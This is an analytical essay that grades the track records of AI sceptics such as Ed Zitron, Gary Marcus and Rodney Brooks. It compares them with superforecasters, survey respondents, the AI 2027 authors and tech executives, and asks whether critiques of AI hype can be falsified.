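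The journalist Timothy B. Lee found mistakes in a spreadsheet that Zitron used to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue. It left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, and treated the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one. Zitron arrived at $3.6 billion and suggested that something was wrong with Anthropic's figures. After correcting the spreadsheet, Lee found that Anthropic's figures added up.

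Luu, an openly hostile reader, marked all these predictions alone, without assigning probabilities or using a baseline. ChatGPT may also have favoured the most quoted predictions. Luu expects his review to contain errors, and he has already corrected one after a reader pointed out that a forecast he had linked to GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. But the revenue and user figures are public, so the main misses don't depend on his judgment.

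The review's verdicts don't depend on the stock market either. AI shares sold off soon after it was published, and on 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Lower share prices don't reduce Gemini's users or make the models worse, and a forecast that had already failed by its deadline is still wrong. The verdict on one of OpenAI's forecasts might change. Zitron had called the forecast so egregious that he was surprised it wasn't a financial crime. Luu noted that OpenAI had met it so far, but in December news reports said that OpenAI was missing revenue targets.

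Zitron's undated forecasts of a collapse could also still come true. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported the kind of financial strain he has been warning about, a record cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. But after several of his forecasts proved wrong, he wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found that he made fewer dated forecasts from then on.

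Heer (2026) reports in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* that when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he answered that he had learned a lot in those two years. Heer thought he was brushing the question off. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) concedes that language models can do more than they used to and can speed up small pieces of work, but he calls their cost inexcusable. Asked to imagine what AI could do in a year, he answers "the same thing, I guess?", a forecast that can be checked in August 2027.

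### Goldblatt's 2,218 claims

A March 2026 audit of Marcus is much larger and much less careful. Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* used Claude and ChatGPT to extract every testable claim from 474 posts in Marcus's newsletter, going back to May 2022. That produced 2,218 claims, which the models graded against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that could be checked, and was most accurate when he pointed to a specific technical fault.

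Goldblatt gave some percentages while answering critics in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. Of 120 claims about made-up answers, 57% (about 68) were rated as supported. Of 63 claims about a bubble, 41% (about 26) were rated as contradicted. He added that the evidence went most strongly against Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that Marcus made them more often as the evidence against them grew.

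The main objection was that no person had checked the verdicts. One reader, latexr, said that nobody could know whether the results were sound. Goldblatt invited corrections, and latexr replied that Goldblatt was asking strangers to do work he should have done himself. Another reader, dvt, looked up a claim that partly automated cars were nowhere near handling real-world driving. Claude had marked it "supported" but recorded no source or reason.

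Goldblatt accepted much of this. He agreed that the dataset had no evidence trail for individual claims, and called it "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict". He also admitted that using a language model to score claims about language models was circular. This is a bigger problem than usual here because the more often Marcus is right that models make things up, the less reliable a model's scores for his claims are.

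Many of the claims are also too easy or too vague to be worth scoring. A reader called cortesi found that the claims marked "supported" included "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand". Claude judged the bubble claims too early, eight months before the sell-off. If Marcus set no date for the crash, "not yet" would have been a better mark than "contradicted".

### Marcus's own lists

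In March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions for the year on Twitter. At the start of 2025 he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3 model. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described 2024 better.

| Marcus's prediction | The opposite | Habryka's mark |
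|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | Fewer than 7 or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Little pressure to cut prices | 1 |
| Very little "moat" (protection from rivals) | Leading companies are secure | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to made-up answers | A robust solution | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost none, or among the fastest ever | 0 |
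| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Very low or very high returns, or few or many winners | 0.1 |

The marks add up to 3.25.

For the first prediction, Habryka used Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least about as much computing power as GPT-4. He counted over 20 from more than ten companies, so the range was wrong, but he gave some credit because Marcus had been pointing at something real. Marcus objected that there were only about two such models when he made the prediction, and that his number had surprised people. A LessWrong reader answered that people in Habryka's circle had expected dozens. Marcus would have received full marks for predicting "seven or more". Habryka's method is hard on precise forecasts like this one, because it requires a range of four numbers to be more likely than all other numbers combined. Someone who had predicted three models would have been much further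 off.

Whether the second prediction was correct depends on what the words in brackets mean. If they define a massive advance, Marcus was right, because OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024. His prediction also went against a prediction market, which another reader found had given GPT-5 a 76% chance in January 2024 of arriving that year. The market's squared error was 0.58, while a 10% forecast would have had a squared error of 0.01.

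But if the words in brackets are only an example, Marcus was wrong. Habryka counted reasoning models as one of the biggest advances in years. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scores 15.5 points above GPT-4o, which supports his view. A reader also pointed out that the strict reading makes the verdict depend on what OpenAI named its products. Half a mark for the prediction seems fair.

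Habryka's zero for corporate adoption also looks harsh. The Economist put adoption in August 2024 at only 5.1% of American companies, but it was growing by about 78% a year on one reading of the US Census Bureau's survey. Giving half a mark here too would bring the total to 4.25. Habryka thought someone could reasonably argue for four, and perhaps five at a stretch.

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and rated his confidence as high in 17, medium in six and low in two. A year later he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. A forecaster who was 95% sure of each one would expect about that many, so by his own scoring Marcus was well calibrated.

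But most of the 17 were easy. Nine predict that something will "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, weak regulation in the US, or OpenAI announcing products long before releasing them. Three of the nine, on unreliability, made-up answers and mistakes in reasoning, overlap heavily. Anyone who expected 2025 to resemble 2024 would have got nearly all nine right. Marcus also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year, which hardly anyone disputed. His prediction that there would be no artificial general intelligence was riskier, because Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025.

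Marcus published no count for the other eight predictions. In one of them, he predicted with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion that October. In his review of 2024, he admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors".

His list for 2026 has the same strengths and weaknesses. He predicted that AI would become an issue in the US midterm elections, and voters backed limits on data centres in nearly every local measure. He also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year the bubble peaked, but Nvidia's shares set their record in October 2026. On 5 November, Marcus (2026) announced that the bubble "may finally have popped", which would put its peak in 2026.

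### The bet with Brundage

At the end of December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a long program without bugs, and turning a mathematician's written proof into a form a computer can check.

Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if he does. Brundage therefore breaks even at a probability *p* of winning where

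**p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000, so p = 10/11 ≈ 91%**

If he took the odds seriously, he was more than 91% sure, which is high confidence for a forecast about ten hard tasks. However, people may be less careful about odds when the money goes to charity.

One of Marcus's high-confidence predictions for 2025 was that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage that year. In December 2025 he judged that none had, and that perhaps none of the tasks had been solved at all. The bet was still open in December 2026. By then AI systems had produced computer-checked proofs of famous theorems, so the proof task looks close to done. But three of the other tasks are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay and make a Nobel-worthy discovery. Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so he needs at least one of those three, and a panel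 of judges will have to agree that the work is good enough.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks set his terms in advance. On 1 January 2018 he published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year until 2050. Each prediction has one of three labels:

- "No earlier than" a year: the event will not happen before then.
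- "By" a year: it will have happened by then.
- "Not in my lifetime": it will not happen before 2050.

Brooks marks each of his predictions accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic as its date passes, and he has never changed the original wording. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that the predictions had held up pretty well, though overall he had been "a little too optimistic". He avoided some questions he knew little about, though in 2018 he nearly predicted that bitcoin, then worth more than $12,000, would fall to $200.

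Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more predictions early, in the summer of 2026. Six were of the "no earlier than" kind, and he counted all six as correct:

- Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities: not before 2028.
- A robot that can help old people with several physical tasks: not before 2028.
- A robot that carries parcels from the van into the house: not before 2028.
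- Electric cars reaching 30% of US car sales: not before 2027.
- A city banning human drivers from a large area: not before 2027.
- Regular orbital flights for paying customers: not before 2027.

The seventh prediction was that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. It failed because one of the two companies in the business was building new vehicles and the other had paused its flights to work on a Moon landing.

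Brooks was right about the six things he said would not happen yet and wrong about the one he said would. Seven predictions are too few to prove much, but this is the pattern to expect from someone who always predicts that nothing will happen. Some of the six were still bold for 2018. Brooks remembers that people took "great offense" at his pessimism about electric cars, which made up less than 8.5% of US sales in 2025. The verdict on his robotaxi prediction also seems likely to hold, although Waymo was already ahead of the ten cities he expected for 2026. It would have to almost quadruple its coverage in 2027 to prove him wrong.

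Brooks marks some of his other predictions less strictly. In 2018 he also predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to start and finish. Waymo now does this. Brooks puts such cases in a category he added in 2025, called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but not in the way companies had promised. He argues that Waymo's cars are not truly driverless, because remote staff advise them in situations they can't handle alone and gig workers come out to close doors that passengers leave open.

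These limits are real. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked junctions across San Francisco while they waited for human advice. But nobody sits in the driver's seat, and most people in 2018 would have called that a driverless taxi. Brooks does count Waymo's cars as driverless for the 50-city prediction, but that doesn't change its result. A stricter judge would mark the 2032 prediction as much too pessimistic.

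He also grades himself generously on language models. In 2018 he predicted that people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He counts language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. His timing was excellent, but language models are a form of deep learning, as he explains in his scorecard when he describes how they work.

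A forecast about hype can come true without the hype critics being right. Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories saying the era of deep learning was over. MIT Technology Review published one in January 2019, three weeks before GPT-2 came out, suggesting that the era might be coming to an end.

### Why the scores differ so much

Marcus's overall score depends first on what the scorer counts. The 63 bubble claims in Goldblatt's dataset are less than 3% of the 2,218. If every one of them had failed, his score would hardly have changed, but the failures would have mattered a great deal to a reader who sold shares because of them. Marcus also repeats himself, so 120 claims about made-up answers amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests. A fairer count would score each distinct forecast once.

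The difficulty of the claims matters as much. Hacker News readers complained that Marcus makes many small claims that even AI enthusiasts accept, such as the claim that chatbots make mistakes, and then uses them to support a much larger claim that the industry will collapse. Scoring each claim separately gives him credit for the small ones even where the large one doesn't follow. One reader suggested linking the claims into chains and taking credit away from a true claim that supports a false one. That would be harder, but it would come closer to measuring whether the whole argument was good.

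A forecaster's score can depend more on who grades it than on anything else. Ray Kurzweil's admirers say that 86% of his predictions came true, while Luu, who graded the same predictions in 2022, found that 7% did. Luu is clearly a strict grader, though he gave the programmer Steve Yegge a good score. Marcus and Habryka disagreed more about the meaning of words such as "massive" and "modest" than about what had happened in 2024. They could have avoided most of the argument by agreeing on numbers in March 2024.

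Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of an STS scholar. Zitron, Marcus and Brooks are easier to audit because they write often for the public and state many of their forecasts plainly. Among the STS scholars, Harry Collins would be the easiest, since he named tests he expected machines to fail. For most of the others, an auditor would first have to extract the forecasts from books and articles.

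## How the critics compare with other forecasters

A score like Marcus's 3.25 out of seven means little without a comparison to other people's forecasts over the same years, many of which were also bad. Two simple baselines help with the comparison. "Nothing changes" is the forecast that next year will look like this one, and "the trend continues" is the forecast that recent growth will continue at the same pace.

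### Trained forecasters and AI experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that events have settled. Four were about how well AI would do on tests, and these are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

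| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If all four are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. A critic who gave the Olympiad medal a 5% chance in 2022 would have scored badly on that question, but slightly better than the superforecasters.

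The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected that by 2024 green hydrogen would be much cheaper than it was, and that machines would capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide as they did.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat either baseline. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both baselines do well on those. The four AI results are different, because the "nothing changes" baseline assigns zero probability to a leap in ability.

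Other groups have a more mixed record. In 2016, 352 AI scientists made forecasts about 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged those forecasts "just right" overall. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a tournament on the website Metaculus underestimated AI test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

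By the mid-2020s, experts were clearly underestimating how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey.

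AI progress was still outpacing forecasts in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, in which respondents predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of three hours and six minutes.

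### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed predictions about 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most respondents came through the website's newsletter and social media posts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so a hype critic would expect this group to overestimate progress. The last column below compares their median forecast with a forecast of no change.

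| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Closer to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Forecast |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Forecast, narrowly |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Forecast |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Forecast |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Forecast |
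| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | Forecast |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Nothing changes |

Respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and greatly overestimated public alarm, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an old revenue figure to start from. Epoch put the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, the top of the growth range many respondents used, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

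People could also add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did. Critics such as Marcus and Zitron were most scornful about revenue, but this crowd of enthusiasts had been too pessimistic about it.

Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the tests than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

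### "AI 2027" and its changing dates

The AI Futures Project published "AI 2027" in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own early forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

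The AI 2027 scenario predicted that the best models from companies like OpenAI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. A company reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted, but OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first, then across categories. Seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They were grading their own predictions, so it is reassuring that they chose the method that gave the lower score. They also marked most of their descriptions of events as on pace, though they admitted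 that some had been easy to predict and that the race between companies was closer than they had expected.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows that the dates had become only slightly earlier by August. After METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

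Their own model had done poorly. From METR's report, they estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Critics accuse them of exaggeration, but this error was an underestimate. It may be smaller than it looks, because METR's figure is uncertain.

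Todd compared several groups over 18 months and concluded that almost everyone except company leaders had expected too little of AI. He has an interest in this result because he had argued for a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, but he also reports his own misses. One was giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, a squared error of 0.86. A similar two-year check of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, found three major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

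The best evidence against forecasters who expect rapid progress comes from OpenAI's and Google's internal data on how their staff use AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used this data to compare the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in real work with the length that benchmark scores suggest for the same models. The benchmark figure was 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The original "AI 2027" curve was more than 110 times too high for both. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses, and he had little data from Anthropic. But a gap this large supports the critics' long-standing point that real work is much messier than a test.

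### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

Marcus scored 16 out of 17 on his high-confidence predictions for 2025, but this doesn't show that he is a better forecaster than the State of AI Report, which mostly predicts unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing or a company passing a certain sum. The report points out that predicting "nothing unusual" would score well but be uninformative. It attaches no probabilities to its predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and it grades its own results.

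Their misses are mostly about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022. They did best on what companies would do with the technology and worst on investment and geopolitics. They say their worst recent miss was a sceptical forecast that investment in humanoid robots would tail off because the robots had no real market.

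### Executives and their deadlines

Company leaders have the worst record on dates, and Elon Musk's is the longest.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself across the US | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | Missed |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2025: Tesla robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
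| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
| Musk, August 2026: AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |
| Musk, December 2026: driverless Teslas work everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | Open |

A German finance article, *Tesla-Chef Elon Musk kann seine Versprechen nicht einlösen* (2026), found that Tesla was still very far from serving half the population almost a year after Musk's deadline. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that Musk now says he is "99% confident" the technology will work across the whole planet. Minutes later, he was more cautious when a shareholder asked about owning one of the company's driverless cars. If the 99% forecast fails, its squared error will be 0.98.

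Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave two dates in his forecasts about AI-written code. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports that the first date passed without AI writing 90% of code. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks that forecast as missed, along with Hinton's about radiologists and Musk's about AI smarter than any human. Of the five forecasts the site has settled, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its results don't show how often executives in general are right.

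Todd suggests a correction for the heads of AI companies: if they promise something in six months, expect it in six to 18. That works fairly well for Amodei. Usage of Anthropic's coding tool had grown more than tenfold in the three months before his September deadline, and Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI was writing most of Google's production code. (Most may still be less than 90%, and Google is one company.)

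Tripling the forecast period doesn't work for Musk's robotaxi forecast. In April 2019, he predicted a million robotaxis within about 20 months. Tripling that period gives April 2024, but Tesla opened its first small service in June 2025.

### Why it is easier to catch a false promise

An executive's promise usually needs several things to go right by one date. Suppose a robotaxi launch needs the software to work, regulators to agree and the factory to deliver, and that each has an independent 60% chance of happening in time. The launch then has a chance of

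**0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22**

A critic who says the company will miss its date is right 78% of the time, even though each part of the promise is more likely than not to come true. The critic doesn't have to know which part will fail or when the cars will arrive. Critics can also choose which promises to attack. In mid-2025, anyone who compared the number of driverless Teslas with the US population could see that half the country wouldn't have them by the end of the year.

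Forecasting when driverless cars would work is much harder than forecasting that Musk would miss his deadlines, because it requires a judgment about all the companies, including those that promised less. Critics of Musk were right about every deadline that has passed, but by November 2026 Tesla was running cars without a safety supervisor in several cities in Texas and Florida. Waymo was much further ahead. Musk declared victory in October after Tesla drove more driverless miles than Waymo in Austin for one week, but nationally Waymo drove seven times as many as Tesla (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

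A missed deadline is some evidence that a technology is harder than its makers thought, but the evidence is weak if they always announce dates that are too early, because they would have missed the deadline however hard the technology was.

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, accuses Musk of quietly moving the date of his AI forecast from 2025 to 2027, and says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times. The criticism is fair, and Marcus would have won the first bet. But in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that AI then made, and Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Anyone who dismissed all technology executives' forecasts because of Musk's record would have dismissed Schmidt's too.

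Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. He doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but thinks the best sceptical arguments count only against predictions about speed and scale. Most critiques of executives' promises also count only against those predictions.

### The critics against the two baselines

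| Kind of prediction | Against "nothing changes" | Against "the trend continues" |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on ability | No better | Worse |
| Stalled progress | No better | Worse, except on OpenAI's pretraining in 2024 and 2025 |
| Failure in use | About level | Level on the economy; worse on programming |
| Collapse of enthusiasm | Worse for 2018 and 2023; no better for 2024 and 2025 | Worse for 2018 and 2023; better for 2024 and 2025 |

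These comparisons are judgements, since few of the critics gave probabilities. For predictions of limits and plateaus, the result is almost true by definition, because a critic who says that models will stop improving is making the "nothing changes" forecast and so can't beat it.

METR's time horizons show how far off a forecast of no change would have been. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025. For the best model three and a half months later, a forecast of no change gives 137 minutes, and METR's older trend, a doubling every seven months, gives about 194. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 290 minutes, so the older trend was too slow but much closer than the forecast of no change.

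Critics did better on the economy, where change was slow. They were right that AI would not transform output or employment by 2026, but Todd reports that most forecasters expected the same. They were also right that chatbots would keep making things up and that hospitals would still need radiologists, but anyone who assumed nothing would change would have predicted both without a theory of language or medicine.

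Share prices are the one area where extrapolating the trend produced poor forecasts. Nvidia's shares roughly tripled between August 2023 and August 2024. Two more years at that rate would have taken them above $1,100, but they never got much above $220. The critics who warned of a bubble in 2024 and 2025 were therefore more accurate than the trend. But the shares later traded both above and below their August 2024 price, so a forecast of no change did at least as well as the critics.

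Marcus's best claim to skill is his 2023 forecast that OpenAI would lose its lead and that a price war would follow. A forecaster who assumed no change would have predicted that OpenAI would stay in front. Marcus also beat a prediction market when he said that GPT-5 would not arrive in 2024. Brooks deserves similar credit for doubting the car companies' timetables in 2018, when many executives were promising robotaxis within a few years, although a forecaster who assumed no change would have doubted them too.

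No like-for-like comparison exists between hype critics as a group and any of these other forecasters. Nobody has published critics' probabilities for the 2022 tournament's questions or scored critics separately in the AI Digest survey. Williams uses the superforecasters' 2.3% to argue that the record on AI's abilities favours people who expected fast progress over "many of their critics", but superforecasters are not hype critics, and some critics might have given the Olympiad result a higher probability. Scholars in science and technology studies are even harder to compare, because most gave neither dates nor probabilities. Marcus's bet with Brundage is the closest thing to a fair contest now running, because both men agreed on its terms.

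## Whether the critiques can be proved wrong at all

Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) can object that their work shouldn't be judged against later events, because they were studying AI hype, not forecasting. This objection holds for some of what they wrote, but for much less than it seems to.

### The defence that critique is not forecasting

The defence is a short argument:

1. STS scholars study what promises do now, such as raising money or shaping laws.
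2. What a promise does now doesn't depend on whether it later comes true.
3. So a technology's later success refutes nothing that these scholars wrote.

Brown and Michael's proposal to look *at* the future instead of *into* it is an early version of the opening premise. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, gives a more recent version in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He calls the grand promises of technology executives "load-bearing predictions" because investment depends on them. One of his examples is Elon Musk telling people not to invest in high-speed rail, since Musk's tunnelling company would make trains irrelevant. Karpf says this "isn't an actual prediction" but an attempt to block a public project that would compete with one of Musk's companies.

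The claim about Musk's motive doesn't depend on the future, since no tunnel he builds later can change what he wanted at the time. But other evidence can count for or against it. The journalist Ashlee Vance reported in a 2015 biography that Musk hoped his Hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger pods in tubes, would lead California to cancel its high-speed rail line. That supports Karpf's claim about the motive. But California kept building the line, so if this was an exercise of power, it doesn't seem to have worked.

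Few critics confined themselves to the present effects of promises. Widder and Hicks wrote that made-up answers had no clear fix, and Bender and Hanna wrote that the bubble will burst. Brown wrote that early hopes are rarely proportionate to results. Karpf sums up the sceptics' view of AI as "this cannot actually replace your radiologist, your lawyer". These are all claims about the technology or the market, and later events can contradict them.

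Calling a promise "hype" also makes a claim that can be proved wrong. If a machine does what its makers promised by the date they promised, they didn't overstate anything, and a critic who called the promise hype was wrong. A scholar who only wants to study the effects of a promise should call it a promise rather than hype.

So the conclusion holds for some sentences in a critical text and not for others. These STS claims survive whatever the models turn out to do:

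- Promises about AI attract money, staff and favourable rules.
- Companies gain when people believe that a technology is inevitable.
- The threat of replacement can hold down wages even if the machine can't do the job.

Each could still be false, but wage data or company records would have to show it, not a benchmark score.

If a technology's success can't count against a claim, its failure can't count in favour of it. A scholar who says that Waymo's driverless rides are beside the point can't then treat the end of Cruise, or the fall in Nvidia's shares, as vindication. Such a scholar also can't give much advice on decisions that depend on what the machines will be able to do, such as whether to train radiologists.

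Karpf doesn't really want critiques to be protected from being proved wrong. He discusses ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to locate gunfire for police. Newspaper coverage in 2012 focused on privacy and assumed that the system worked. In 2024 an audit found that ShotSpotter wasted New York police officers' time. Karpf thinks journalists should have asked much earlier whether it worked. A critique that addresses that question can be proved wrong, and police departments could have used it before they spent millions.

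### Words without a test, missing dates and warnings that people heed

A forecast can also be impossible to check because its key word has no agreed test. "Understanding" is the usual example. Bender and Koller suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding, and someone can say the same about any task a machine learns to do.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* (December 2024), Marcus returned to the weaknesses that he and Ernest Davis had found in GPT-3, including its causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning, and wrote that none had been "remotely robustly solved". He was right that a system can get a published example correct and still make the same kind of error elsewhere. But he named no score at which a weakness would count as robustly solved. Although AI systems have since proved famous theorems,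 he could still point to a mistake in a simple sum and say that their mathematical reasoning isn't robust.

Ed Zitron openly removed the dates from his forecasts. He wrote in a post that it wasn't useful to "attach things to time", but that he stood by his prediction. According to a footnote in Luu's review, he also said he would set out "what the terms of the bubble popping actually are". Listing those terms is an improvement, because readers won't have to argue afterwards about whether a bubble burst. But without a date, the list can't prove him wrong, because events that haven't happened could still happen later.

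He also has a great many doubts in reserve. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper on his "layers of skepticism". By her account, Zitron doubts that AI is a thing at all, that it has uses, that the uses are worth money, that the revenue is real, that the data centres will go up, and more. Piper complains that he ends up with too many "impossibility assertions" to sort by plausibility. A little arithmetic shows why such a pile is hard to refute. Suppose a critic holds eight independent doubts, each with only a 20% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is

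**1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83**

Real doubts about AI overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a critic who raises eight doubts, each unlikely to prove correct, can usually point to one that did.

Some warnings do not come true because people act on them. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, urged regulators to ban the use of software marketed as able to read emotions in important decisions about people's lives. Microsoft withdrew such features from its face-analysis service in 2022, and since February 2025 European Union law has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions. If hardly any European schools use it in 2030, that will be little evidence of whether the warning was sound, and countries without a ban would be a better test.

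Most of the failed predictions about AI can't be excused on the grounds that people heeded them and so changed the outcome. Nobody stopped scaling up language models because Marcus said they were hitting a wall. If investors had heeded the warnings about a bubble, they would have sold and pushed prices down, but prices rose for years.

### Being early, and other excuses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than they should have, and offered seven kinds of defence. Experts whose forecasts came true seldom applied the same arguments to their own successes, and hardly any said they had only just been right. The AI versions of these defences below are invented, though critics have said things close to several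 of them.

| Defence | A version about AI | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions never held | "I meant models trained only on text" | The original forecast contained the condition |
| An outside shock intervened | "A winter had begun, and ChatGPT ended it" | The shock had nothing to do with the forecaster's subject |
| It almost happened | "Private investment did fall by 27% in 2022" | Independent evidence shows how close it came |
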